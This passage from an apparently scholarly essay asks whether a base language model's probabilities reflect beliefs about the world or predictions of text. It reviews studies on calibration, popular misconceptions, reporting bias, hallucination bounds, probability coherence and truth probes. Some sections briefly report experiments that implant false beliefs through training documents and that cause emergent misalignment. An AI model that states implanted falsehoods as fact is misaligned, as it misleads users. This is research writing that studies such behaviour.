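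Researchers usually test such a network by comparing the correct solution with one wrong solution and counting how often the correct one gets the higher probability. Krestnikov distrusts this method. Suppose an error can take ten forms and the network hasn't memorised which one appeared. It might give the correct solution 0.5 and each wrong solution 0.05. The correct solution would win every comparison by ten to one, although the network put just as much probability on errors as on the truth. Krestnikov therefore adds up every error that his generator could have produced:

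*share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(error) over all possible errors)*

A network that copies frequencies has a share of 50%, however many forms the error can take. The two methods gave very different results for random errors:

| Parameters | Pairs won by the correct solution | Share against the one error in the corpus | Share against all possible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 65.5% | 18.6% |
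| 12 million | 84.1% | 76.0% | 31.6% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 80.3% | 44.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 77.6% | 59.0% |

In pairwise comparisons, networks of every size appear to favour the truth strongly. When the truth is compared with all possible errors, only the largest of these four networks favours it, and only by nine percentage points. The low shares of the smallest networks don't show that they favour falsehood, because a network with 3.5 million parameters, trained on a related corpus with no errors, still put about a third of the probability on wrong answers absent from its training data.

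With a single false rule, the correct solution was the more probable one in 43.5% to 48.8% of pairs at all four network sizes. Corrupted solutions were slightly shorter on average, which makes them more probable. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the range rose to between 46.7% and 49.3%. So the networks treated a consistent false rule much like correct mathematics. When 60% of the training solutions followed the false rule, the false solution was the more probable one in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, it was in 90%. These comparisons can't be distorted by probability being split among several wrong solutions, because a single rule produces only one wrong solution per problem.

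Krestnikov then trained larger networks, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. The correct solution's share was 54.5% to 56.8% against random errors, and about 50% against a single false rule. In a third kind of corpus, one digit in the problem determined which error appeared, and the correct solution's share fell to 43% to 45%. These errors were as false as the random ones, but the network could learn to predict them. They were also less varied, with about ten possible errors per problem instead of 17 or 18. But variety alone can't explain the low share. When equally varied errors depended on two or three digits, which made them harder to predict, the share was 48% to 49% in the two smallest of these networks.

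This suggests that the networks favour regularity, and that correct mathematics does well because it is regular and loses its advantage when the errors are regular too. Krestnikov cautions that the lower share in the third corpus may only mean that those networks were less sure of the correct answer. He also found one exception, a single false rule that changed only the first multiplication in each solution. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution had a share of 55.6% against this rule, and he has no tested explanation for this result.

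The paper's title refers to an explanation he no longer claims to have established. In the first version, he argued that networks favor whichever set of answers they can store more compactly. His main evidence was that replacing one false rule with two raised the correct solution's win rate in pairwise comparisons from 47% to 79%. But its share against all possible errors barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, so the apparent gain came from splitting the errors between the two rules.

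Even the advantage over random errors is a mistake by the standard of pretraining, because half of the solutions in the corpus are wrong. The mistake adds little to the loss, since a forecaster who gives 0.59 to something that happens half the time has an average penalty of 0.710 nats instead of 0.693. The network also responds to frequency, and when each problem had four random errors for every correct solution, the correct share at 86 million parameters fell to 36%, compared with the 20% that copying the corpus proportions would give. A defender of the world claim can point to the network's bias towards the truth, but it is weak and disappeared in most of the tests with a consistent false rule.

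### Choosing the most probable answer

A model's answers can be more accurate than its authors' even if its probabilities follow their frequencies exactly. In the example with ten possible errors, sampling at a temperature of 1 produces the correct solution half the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the correct solution's probability rises to 0.25 / (0.25 + 10 × 0.0025), or 0.91, and always choosing the most probable solution raises it to 1. Lowering the temperature helps because the mistaken authors are split among ten errors, so each error is less probable than the correct solution.

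Krestnikov also tested what his networks wrote when they always chose the most probable next token. At 86 million parameters, networks trained on data with random errors solved 52.8% of new problems, and those trained on data with a consistent false rule solved 35.5%. He warns that splitting may also have contributed to this difference. So if a model at a low temperature outperforms the people it learned from, its averaged distribution may still include all their mistakes with undiminished probability. Such a result supports the evidence claim, because the pattern of agreement helps identify the right answer, but it doesn't support the claim that the original probabilities are credences about the world.

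### Which sources a model learns from

In Krestnikov's corpora, correct and corrupted solutions have the same style. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, varied the style and kept the frequencies equal. They further trained LLaMA-2-7B, a pretrained model, on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had two conflicting sets of facts, with five texts for each set. For example, the newspaper-style texts might say that Olivia Hamilton was born in Nanjing and the novel-style texts that she was born in Paris. The researchers then checked which version of each fact the model gave the higher probability.

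The newspaper version won 63.9% of the time against novels and 60.7% against social media posts. Scientific reports did about as well as newspapers, and well-spelled texts won 59.5% of the time against badly spelled ones. Newspapers still beat novels when the test sentences were written like a novel, so the model wasn't just favouring the version that matched the test's style. Each fact had only one rival, so splitting can't explain the result. But a win by 0.51 to 0.49 counts as much as one by 0.99 to 0.01, so these percentages don't show how far the probabilities were from equal.

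This departure from frequency favours a style. It can't favour truth directly, because the people are fictional and neither version is true. But on the real web, newspapers are usually more reliable than novels about where people were born, so the same preference could make a model's output more accurate.

Li and colleagues think the model had learned which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of its training data. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers and arranged for other texts to support one group's reports more often. The corpus contained only two reports about some people, one from each group, and the model tended to favour the one from the group whose other reports had more support. The researchers could also remove the model's preference for newspapers over novels by giving both equal support, and reverse it by giving the novels nine times as much.

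So the model did more than count documents. It applied what it had learned about a source to facts on which the source had no support. A sensible reader weighs testimony in a similar way, but the model judged sources by whether they agreed with other text, and copies of a false report also agree with one another.

Hase and colleagues cite a similar finding by Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) that, during further training, language models sometimes learn more from data that help them predict later data than from noisy data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues attribute this to meta-learning, meaning that earlier training has taught the model how to learn. This departure from frequency favours whatever helps the model predict, which will be the truth only if the later data are true.

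A model may also learn how reliable an author is and continue the author's text accordingly. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), Joshi and colleagues trained a small transformer on arithmetic equations from simulated agents, some more truthful than others. In one version of the corpus, agents with similar rates of true answers formed a recognisable type, which the researchers call a truthful persona. They tested the transformer on new agents whose equations it had seen for only some operations. When the corpus contained a truthful persona, the transformer gave true answers more probability for more truthful agents. Without one, the results varied widely.

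As we would expect from an author mixture, this network gave the correct answer less probability when the author was often wrong, even though the arithmetic was the same. It could also apply what it had learned about an author to operations it had never seen that author perform. A model with this ability might continue a careful historian's text accurately even if its average over all authors was badly wrong.

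### What small artificial corpora leave out

Truth has an advantage over error in arithmetic that it lacks in many other subjects. A network can learn the rule that gives the correct answer to 17 × 6, but it has to memorise or guess random errors. No such rule gives a person's birthplace from her name. Krestnikov also altered Wikipedia paragraphs consistently, replacing every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo". The original paragraph won only 45.9% to 48.7% of comparisons with the altered one.

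But consistently swapping names produces an unusually coherent falsehood, because it preserves most of the connections between facts. Someone who claims the Moon landings were faked has to explain the rock samples, the radio signals that other countries received and the silence of thousands of engineers. The true story might therefore be easier for a large network to predict. These artificial corpora contain little or no such evidence, so experiments on them can't show how much the evidence in a real corpus would favor the true account.

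Their authors are also simpler than real ones. Those in the experiments by Andreas and by Betz and Richardson write only what they believe. None of them writes a novel, makes a joke, or reports a claim in order to refute it, so these experiments don't show how a network would separate such writing from sincere assertion.

It is also unclear how the results change with model size. Li and colleagues found that larger models had a stronger preference for newspapers over social media, but in Krestnikov's larger networks the correct solution's advantage over random errors hardly changed between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters. He trained only two networks for most conditions at the largest sizes, and he makes no claims about the much larger models that companies deploy.

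## Measurements of real base models

The training data of real base models doesn't record what each author believes. But many questions have known answers, so researchers can check whether a model's probabilities match how often it is right. For base models they often do, and this is the strongest evidence that the averaged distribution is the model's own credence.

### Measuring calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if, of the claims she gives 80%, about 80% are true. To test a language model, researchers ask it many questions, record the probability of its favourite answer to each, and group the questions by that probability. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with these results:

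| Average confidence | Questions | Correct answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 200 | 62 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 300 | 147 | 0.49 |
| 0.70 | 300 | 180 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 200 | 182 | 0.91 |

This model is well calibrated except in the third row, where it is overconfident by 0.10. Its expected calibration error is 0.037, which is the average gap between confidence and share correct, weighted by the number of questions in each row.

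The early tests used multiple-choice questions, where a single token such as "B" is the whole answer. Kadavath and colleagues reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that large models were well calibrated on such questions. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that the base version of GPT-4 was also well calibrated on them, and that its calibration was worse after preference training.

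Free answers are harder to score, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different texts with the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sampled 50 responses to each question from each model, at a temperature of 1, and grouped the responses that gave the same answer. For full-sentence answers, a second language model extracted the short answer from each sentence, and for non-mathematical questions it also judged which answers were equivalent. The share of responses in the largest group counted as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 responses named Paris, in any wording, the confidence was 0.70.

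The experiments used four sets of questions: school mathematics problems (GSM8K), mostly competition-level mathematics (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA), and factual questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models (SimpleQA). The models came from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families and had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. In over 650 experiments, only base models that answered immediately, in a few words or a sentence, were reliably calibrated on all four sets. Base models with less than a billion parameters were wrong more often than the large ones, but they were correspondingly less confident, so they were also well calibrated. *BaseCal* (2026) likewise found that base models were better calibrated than their post-trained versions on free-form questions, in all three model families it examined.

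### Why predicting text produces calibration

Pretraining never scores a model on its confidence in an answer, so this result needs an explanation. In the third row of the table, which matches an example from Nakkiran and colleagues, a model gives its top answers a probability of 0.70 but is right 60% of the time. Lowering the 0.70 to 0.60 and raising the other answers in proportion would reduce its average penalty on those questions by about 0.023 nats. Pretraining adjusts a model to reduce its average penalty, so a well-trained model should already have any such correction that is easy to find.

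They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated, in their sense, exactly when no adjustment of this type would lower its loss. They don't prove that pretraining finds every easy adjustment, but they consider this assumption plausible and give partial results that support it.

The adjustment is easy only if the network can predict, before it writes the first token, how likely it is to end up with each answer. It doesn't have to identify the correct answer. A network can plausibly make this prediction for the capital of France, but not for a problem that takes ten steps of algebra. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predicted that base models would lose their calibration if they reasoned step by step before answering, and on the mathematics problems the models did, becoming underconfident. On the school problems, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right but often had only a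 modest lead over the others.

The researchers also tested the explanation more directly. They trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, right after the model read a school mathematics problem, what answers it would eventually give. Where the add-on predicted these accurately, the base model tended to be well calibrated.

### What calibration leaves open

The evidence claim holds because a base model's probabilities carry real information about what is true. They are therefore worth checking when deciding how far to trust the model's answer to a trivia question. But this is not enough to establish the world claim.

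In a quiz, the text that follows a question is the correct answer. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9, we can describe this as a prediction that the next words will name Paris, or as a belief that Paris is the capital of France, and both descriptions get the same score against the answer key. Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation relies only on the first description. It predicts that a model will be calibrated on a set of questions if it has in effect trained on similar text. If popular mistakes usually followed the questions in that text, the same reasoning would predict calibration to the mistakes.

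The experiments also didn't measure the prior predictive distribution, because every prompt began with five questions and their correct answers. A person who has just answered five questions correctly will probably get the next one right too, so the examples shift the author weights towards people who know the answers. In the Moon example, an informed author asserts the landings with probability 0.98 and the average author with probability 0.771. Good calibration after five correct answers is therefore little evidence about the average over all authors.

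Calibration can also hide large errors, because it is an average over questions. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.80 on each of 1,000 questions. It answers 792 of 960 ordinary questions correctly, but only 8 of 40 questions about popular misconceptions. With 800 correct answers in total, it is perfectly calibrated, even though it gets four out of five of the misconception questions wrong. Kalai and Vempala similarly note that a weather forecaster who predicts the annual average chance of rain every day is calibrated.

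Nakkiran and colleagues tested only the probability of each model's most probable answer. They note that calibration for every possible answer is too much to expect in general. But the view is about the model's credence in any proposition, including unlikely ones.

To tell the text claim from the world claim, we need cases where they predict different numbers. This happens when most of the relevant text is wrong, or when people rarely write down what is true.

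### Popular misconceptions

Lin, Hilton and Evans designed TruthfulQA (2021) for the first kind of case. It consists of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of a false belief. *HalluLens* (2025) notes in a survey of such tests that these falsehoods appear frequently in training data, and that larger models tended to be less truthful. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) cites the comparison between two base models, in which GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was 17% less truthful than GPT-Neo, with 125 million.

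We would expect this if the text claim is true. A larger network predicts text better, so if most people who discuss a question repeat a myth, the larger network will repeat it more often. But part of the difference may come from the scoring. TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a small model can score well by writing something vague or irrelevant. The test therefore also records how many answers are informative.

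GPT-J is old, and newer base models know far more. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) ran a different test on models at various points during pretraining. The prompts contained examples of obviously true or obviously false claims, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan." The test claims were misconceptions or surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. A model would get these wrong if it had learned from the examples to judge whether claims sound true rather than whether they are true. Models switched back and forth between these two criteria as pretraining went on, with no steady improvement.

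The examples in this test fitted both rules equally well, so the result shows only which rule a model applied. A model that applied the wrong rule may still have had the information to apply the other. The result is still evidence against the idea that more pretraining will steadily bring a model's output closer to the truth. Misconceptions also persist after further training. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), an instruction-tuned model gave answers that were both truthful and informative on only 61.1% of the TruthfulQA questions.

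A defender of the view can accept all these results and say that the model has false beliefs. That reply would be hard to sustain if the model's probabilities matched the frequencies in the text even where no author believes what those frequencies suggest.

### Bananas and coins

Reporting bias provides such cases. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) counted short sequences of words in large collections of text and found that the bias was a particular problem in text from the internet. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik and colleagues, 2021) divided objects into those with one typical colour, those with a few and those that can be any colour, then counted how often writers mention a colour for each. Writers mentioned colour less often for objects with one typical colour.

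Paik and colleagues also found that language models' colour predictions were closer to the frequencies of colours in text than to people's judgements of which colours are typical. People who write about a green banana don't think that bananas are usually green, so the models can't have learned to call bananas green from mistaken authors.

*Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022) tested models on the typical colour of objects and found that GPT-3 and Google's PaLM came much closer to people's judgements than earlier, smaller models had. But this doesn't favour the world claim over the text claim. People complete "The typical colour of a banana is" with "yellow", but they may well fill the blank in "She picked up the ___ banana" with "green". A good predictor of text should match both, so the more capable a base model is, the more we should expect its answer about bananas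 to depend on the sentence it has to complete.

Coins allow a more exact test, because everyone agrees on the right probability. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave open models 50 prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails". Every model favoured heads, including base models such as Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and OLMoE.

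People also favour heads. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) cites research by Bar-Hillel and colleagues in which over 80% of the coin sequences people made up began with heads. A preference for heads is therefore a reasonable prediction of what someone will write, but it is wrong as a credence about a fair coin.

Gupta and colleagues then added the sentence "When I flip coins, they land on heads X% of the time" to the prompt and varied the percentage. The base models generally still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Model size made little difference, at least among the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

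The second result fits neither claim well. Someone who believed the sentence would lower her credence in heads to 0.20, and someone predicting text should also expect fewer heads after reading it. The base models' output here looks more like a default that a single unusual sentence was too weak to change, and it was probably not a good prediction of anything.

Actual flips changed the predictions much more. Three example flips in the prompt improved them considerably, although even 100 didn't make them fully match the coin's true rate. To see how the models updated, Gupta and colleagues used sequences in which the coin landed heads 75% of the time for the first 50 flips and 25% for the next 50. The predictions fit a version of Bayes' rule fairly well in which older flips count for less. This version multiplies the earlier evidence by a factor γ, slightly below 1, before adding each new flip.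 With γ = 0.9, for example, a flip from ten tosses ago counts about a third as much as the latest one.

The researchers attribute most of the error to the model's prior and only a little to how it updates. So a base model can respond to evidence roughly as a rational believer would and still have a prior that comes from what people write about coins. The view treats that prior as the model's own credence.

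### The falsehoods that good prediction requires

So far the errors have come from errors or gaps in the text. Kalai and Vempala's lunch example showed that good prediction can require false claims even if every document is true. Their theorem gives a lower limit on the rate of such claims. With a probability of at least 99%:

*rate of false claims ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true claims / possible false claims) − 7/√n*

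Here *n* is the number of training documents. Suppose there are a million documents, half of the facts appear once, the miscalibration is 0.02, and there are a million possible false claims for every true one. The model must then make false claims at a rate of at least 0.5 − 0.02 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 0.47.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The documents come independently from a source that doesn't change.
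- Each document contains at most one fact, and no errors.
- False claims of the relevant kind vastly outnumber true ones.
- Nothing in the training data makes one unseen claim much likelier than another.

The last assumption excludes arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule, and people who eat the same lunch every day. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that the corpus repeats, such as the titles of well-known articles.

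"Miscalibration" in this theorem means a mismatch with the source text. A model is calibrated if the claims to which it gives a certain probability have that same probability, on average, in the source. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the framework counts any claim the source can produce as a fact and has no other notion of truth. If the source were a thousand novels set on one imaginary planet, the novels' claims about its inhabitants would count as facts, and the theorem would still hold.

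A model that only recited its training documents would make no false claims, but it would be badly miscalibrated because it would give probability 0 to the new facts in half of tomorrow's posts.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that respond to prompts and to corpora in which people sometimes write "I don't know". They start with the task of sorting valid statements from an equal number of random errors, where a statement is classed as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that the model's error rate when it generates text is at least about twice its error rate at sorting. For birthdays that never appear in the corpus, sorting is wrong half the time, so nearly every birthday the model generates will be wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the corpus appear exactly once, a base model should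 get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

This proof also requires a small mismatch between the model and the text, and Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining produces one. Their measure of the mismatch equals the rate at which the loss would change if one rescaled the model's probabilities for the statements it classifies as valid. If this rate isn't zero, some rescaling would lower the loss. The argument resembles that of Nakkiran and colleagues, but it covers only one confidence threshold instead of the whole range.

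Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the earlier theorem in controlled simulations. The rate of false claims rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared once. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the model's probabilities match the source less well, but in some cases it halved the rate of false claims.

The theorem doesn't refute the view, because a model that is bound to state falsehoods can still have probabilities that match sensible credences. Someone who knows nothing about Mia's birthday should have a credence of 1/365 in each date. If a model also gives each date 1/365 and writes one, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365, although its probabilities are exactly what that person's evidence supports. The theorem assumes an error-free corpus, and with such a corpus the text probability of an arbitrary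 fact can equal a sensible world credence in it. The false birthdays come from drawing a single date and writing it down as though it were known.

### Do the probabilities fit together?

A set of credences should also obey the laws of probability. The best-known tests of this on released language models didn't use base models. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of LLaMA-2 in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*. They instructed each model to reply with a number between 0 and 1, using a system message, which is a feature of chat models.

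They asked about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England in 2025. Separate prompts asked for the probability of each event and of several combinations. By the laws of probability, this sum should be zero:

*P(rainy) + P(cold but not rainy) − P(rainy or cold)*

The models' answers broke such rules systematically. Sums with more positive terms relative to negative ones came out further above zero. Human judgements show the same pattern. One explanation is that the reported numbers lie closer to one half than the underlying probabilities do. Suppose the underlying probabilities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, which satisfy the rule because 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. If a forecaster moves each of them a fifth of the way towards 0.5, she reports 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, and the sum becomes 0.34 + 0.26 − 0.50 = 0.10.

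Zhu and Griffiths suggest that training to predict the next word leads models to combine samples with a prior, as people do according to one theory of human judgement. More simply, models may have learned the pattern from the numbers people write. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. In both the GPT and the LLaMA series, the larger model came closer to coherence.

*Latent Coherence* (2026) measures how well current frontier models follow the law of total probability, which links the probability of an event to its probabilities under each possible condition. The evaluation separates real incoherence from noise caused by rewording a question. Of seven models, two were coherent to within about 2 percentage points on average, and three were persistently incoherent. Within every model, large violations were associated with inaccurate answers.

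These results show that a language model's judgements can be nearly coherent, but they don't show that pretraining alone makes them so. The evidence for base models is thin. For instance, Gupta and colleagues' probabilities for heads and tails add up to 1 only because the researchers divided each by their total. If the text claim is true, incoherence in a base model would be unsurprising, since even an ideal predictor of text can give incoherent answers to different prompts. Coherence across prompts written by very different people would be more interesting, because the text claim gives us less reason to expect it.

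### What goes into the corpus now

All these tests treat a base model as a predictor of what people write. That description is less accurate for recent models, because developers routinely remove duplicates, select text more carefully, and add text that other models wrote. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models from two families trained this way, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. According to the Qwen2.5 technical report (2024), the developers filtered documents with earlier instruction-tuned models. They also reduced the share of text from social media, entertainment and online shopping, and increased the share from science and technology. For Qwen3 (2025), they used earlier Qwen models to generate trillions of tokens, including textbooks, instructions, and questions with answers.

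In the author mixture, filtering changes the author weights and synthetic text adds a new author. In the Moon example, suppose a filter removes 80% of the documents by mistaken authors and trolls, and no others. The text probability of the landings rises from 0.771 to 0.88. If the developer then doubles the corpus by adding synthetic textbooks, 99% of which assert the landings, the probability rises to 0.94.

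The output is now closer to the truth, partly because someone has judged which documents are reliable. This gives the world claim some support that it lacks for an unfiltered corpus. Hofweber and colleagues allow that a model may acquire beliefs if developers choose its training text because it is true. A quality filter partly selects for truth, although it may select for good spelling and a confident tone as much as for accuracy. But the model's probabilities still match the remaining text, which usually includes novels, and characters in those novels may deny the landings.

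Synthetic text can also make the majority answer more common in the corpus than it is among human authors. Suppose people split 60 to 40 on a question, and a chat model always gives the majority answer. If that model writes half of the documents on the subject, the text probability of the majority answer rises from 0.60 to 0.80 without any new evidence.

A base model is also more likely to answer a bare question as an assistant would when its training corpus contains more questions followed by chat models' replies. Its answer may then look like the model's own opinion when it is mainly a prediction of what an assistant would write.

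This complicates the calibration results, since some of the base models in those tests were trained on a lot of question-and-answer text written by other models. The Pythia models are a cleaner test because their corpus dates from 2020, before chat models became common. The corpus is also public, so a researcher can count the documents that assert a statement and compare the count with the model's probability. But the Pythia models are much weaker than current models, and a weak model may fail to reflect the truth because it hasn't learned enough.

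## Tests for a separate estimate of truth inside the model

The forecaster in the Moon example has in mind both her credence *c* that the landings happened and the probability *q* that the next document will assert them. A base model outputs only *q*. If the network also contains something like *c*, then *q* is a poor candidate for the model's credence, because that internal estimate is a better one. Otherwise, *q* may be the best candidate, though the model might also have no credences at all.

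### Reading truth from activations

As a network processes a sentence, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier whose only input is the activations from one layer and whose output is a number between 0 and 1. To train a truth probe, researchers run statements labelled true or false through the network, record the activations at the last word, and adjust the probe until its outputs match the labels. They use the last word because information flows only from earlier words to later ones, so the activations at "earth" in "The earth is round" can't reflect the words after it.

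Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes of this kind on OPT-6.7b, a base model, using about 6,000 statements on six subjects. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on another base model, LLaMA 30b. They tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. On scientific facts, the probes were right 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the layer. Then they negated some of the facts, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned a feature that correlates with truth in simple positive sentences but not elsewhere.

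Burns and colleagues (2022) proposed a method that needs no labels. It trains a probe on pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". If the probe's outputs for the two sentences are *p* and *n*, its penalty is:

*(1 − p − n)² + (the smaller of p and n)²*

The first term of the loss is lowest when the outputs add up to 1, as credences in a proposition and its negation should. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. But it also penalizes moderate credences, since outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 add 0.16 to the loss while outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 add only 0.0001. At best, the method could show which of two sentences a model takes to be true, but not how confident it is. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on LLaMA 30b, accuracy was between 50% and 57%, and 50% is the lowest score possible. In two of the three layers they report, the probe had mostly learned to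 detect negation. It gave positive sentences about 0.97 or more on average and negated ones less than 0.04, whether or not they were true.

LLaMA 30b is an early model, and probes may find more in newer ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) offers preliminary evidence that only capable models have a consistent truth direction, meaning a pattern of activations that separates true from false statements across different kinds of sentence. But the paper leaves open whether the models use this pattern when they predict text.

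An accurate probe shows only that the activations contain information about truth, which the network might never use. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose that a belief-like state should be accurate, cohere with related states, work the same way across topics, and help determine the output.

### Truth or common belief

A probe that seems to detect truth may instead detect what people commonly believe. Researchers can only train probes on statements they can label with confidence, and most people who know about the subject agree on those. Suppose a test has 1,000 statements and common opinion is right about 980 of them. A probe that detects common opinion will score 98%, and only the other 20 statements could distinguish it from a probe that detects truth. If the researchers share the popular mistake about some of those 20, the common-opinion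 probe may score higher than the truth probe. Levinstein and Herrmann note that one of the data sets they used includes the claim that humans have five senses, which is widely believed but not clearly true.

Checking the probe's outputs for coherence can't show whether the probe tracks truth or common opinion, because the probability that most people believe a claim and the probability that they don't also add up to 1.

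This explanation is especially plausible for a base model, because a record of what people generally say would obviously help a network predict text. Such a record would be part of *q*, so finding it would not be evidence for a separate *c*.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that after chat models were trained on documents asserting false claims, truth probes placed those claims closer to known truths than to known falsehoods. We would expect this result if the probes were detecting a record of common assertions, but also if they were detecting the beliefs of a sensible reader who trusted the documents and had little other evidence. To tell these explanations apart, we need claims that a model has reason to assert but also good reason to think false.

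### Playing a character

Role-play provides such claims. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had two chat models, Llama 3.3 70B-Instruct and Qwen 3 8B-Instruct, play ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five general types from particular eras. For each character, the researchers collected false claims that people of the time believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light, and false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Both kinds of claim are false by present-day knowledge, so comparing them varies only what the character would say.

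One set of probes was trained on 800 true and 800 false statements, and the outputs were rescaled so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. These scores aren't credences. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that probes of this general kind measure distance from a dividing line, not calibrated probabilities, so a score of 0.43 doesn't mean the model is 43% sure.

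The researchers also tested how firmly the models held to the claims. They put a false claim into the model's own earlier reply, objected that many experts disagree, and recorded how often the model defended it. In a separate test, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. The results for Llama were:

| Further training | False claims tested | Change in probe score | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
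|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | Beliefs of the character's era | +0.05 | 14% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | Beliefs of the character's era | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | Mostly harmful falsehoods | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training is a longer procedure that trains a model on a written description of a character's outlook and then on the character's reflections about itself. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of bad answers, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. The probe figure for emergent misalignment covers claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible, while the other two figures in that row cover a wider range of claims.

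The first row is the most relevant here. After training on 300 answers, Llama took on the character's identity in 98% of tests, yet the probe gave the false beliefs of the character's era a score of only 0.43, compared with 0.86 for true claims that the character would also have accepted. Prompting alone also produced convincing role-play with little change in the probe's scores. But for all 15 characters, prompting did raise the scores of false claims the character would have believed relative to those of false claims the character would have rejected.

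Llama was also more likely to defend claims with higher probe scores. It defended about 7% of claims that scored one standard deviation below average and 27% of those that scored one standard deviation above. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) similarly found that probe readings predict whether a model will retract its own wrong answers. These correlations make it more likely that the network uses what the probe detects, but they don't prove it.

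So a network can write that the aether transmits light while its activations place the claim closer to falsehoods than its output suggests. Sturgeon and colleagues found that the pattern separating the two kinds of false claim was almost unrelated to the truth pattern, so the probe wasn't just detecting what the character would say. However, hardly anyone today believes in the aether, so a probe that detected present-day opinion would give much the same results. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. Testing whether a probe detects truth or current opinion would require claims that most people now get wrong.

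There is also evidence that these patterns can change with context. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes replaying conversations to a Gemma model in a chat setting. In one, the model's side starts with the spiritual power of chakras and ends with a claim to be a god. The activations for general questions still separated factual answers from false ones, but for questions related to the conversation the pattern reversed, so that factual answers looked false and vice versa. This suggests that a probe may sometimes detect something closer to "true according to this text" than to "true".

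These results may not apply to base models. Developers train a chat model to play an assistant who gives accurate answers, and the probe may have detected that assistant's opinion while the model was playing another role. A base model has no such default character. But pretraining requires it to continue text by people who are wrong about many things, so it could plausibly keep an estimate of what is true separate from what the writer would say. Researchers would have to test a base model to show that it does.

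### Predicting a speaker's mistakes

Darwin's opinions were already in the training data, whereas the research note *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes a test using new opinions attributed to the chat model itself. The researchers wrote about 20,000 documents saying that Qwen3 mistakenly believes some claim, and trained Qwen3-32B on them. If the network predicts what Qwen3 would say, it should make the mistake when prompted as Qwen3 but not when prompted as Claude, another company's assistant. If it gives the best answer it can, it should answer the same way under either name.

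The model stated several obscure, harmless falsehoods about biochemistry more often as Qwen3 than as Claude. An instruction to role-play as Qwen3 had the largest effect. The model adopted harmful falsehoods much less. When the researchers put the documents in the prompt instead of training on them, the model accepted that Qwen3 believed the false claim but didn't adopt the claim at all.

They also trained the model on events from 2025 and on the statement that Qwen3's knowledge ends in October 2024. Although the model had learned about the events, it sometimes answered as a character who hadn't. It declined to answer questions about them, citing its cutoff date, in 5% of cases as Qwen3, 2% as Claude, and 17% when told to role-play as Qwen3.

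The researchers had expected a stronger effect and regard the result as mostly negative. They conclude that Qwen3-32B behaves somewhat like a predictor but is mostly better described as just being Qwen3. They add that the model may have treated its name as an instruction to behave like that character, in which case the experiment provides less evidence about prediction.

Even a moderate effect shows that a network can learn both that a claim is false and that a certain speaker will assert it, and that the speaker's name can determine which of the two it uses to answer. We expect a base model to do this at least as readily, since pretraining gives it no reason to avoid a speaker's harmful mistakes. But the documents stated outright that the claim was false, and ordinary text seldom labels mistakes so clearly. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a base model can work out for itself which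 claims are mistakes.

### One belief behind many answers

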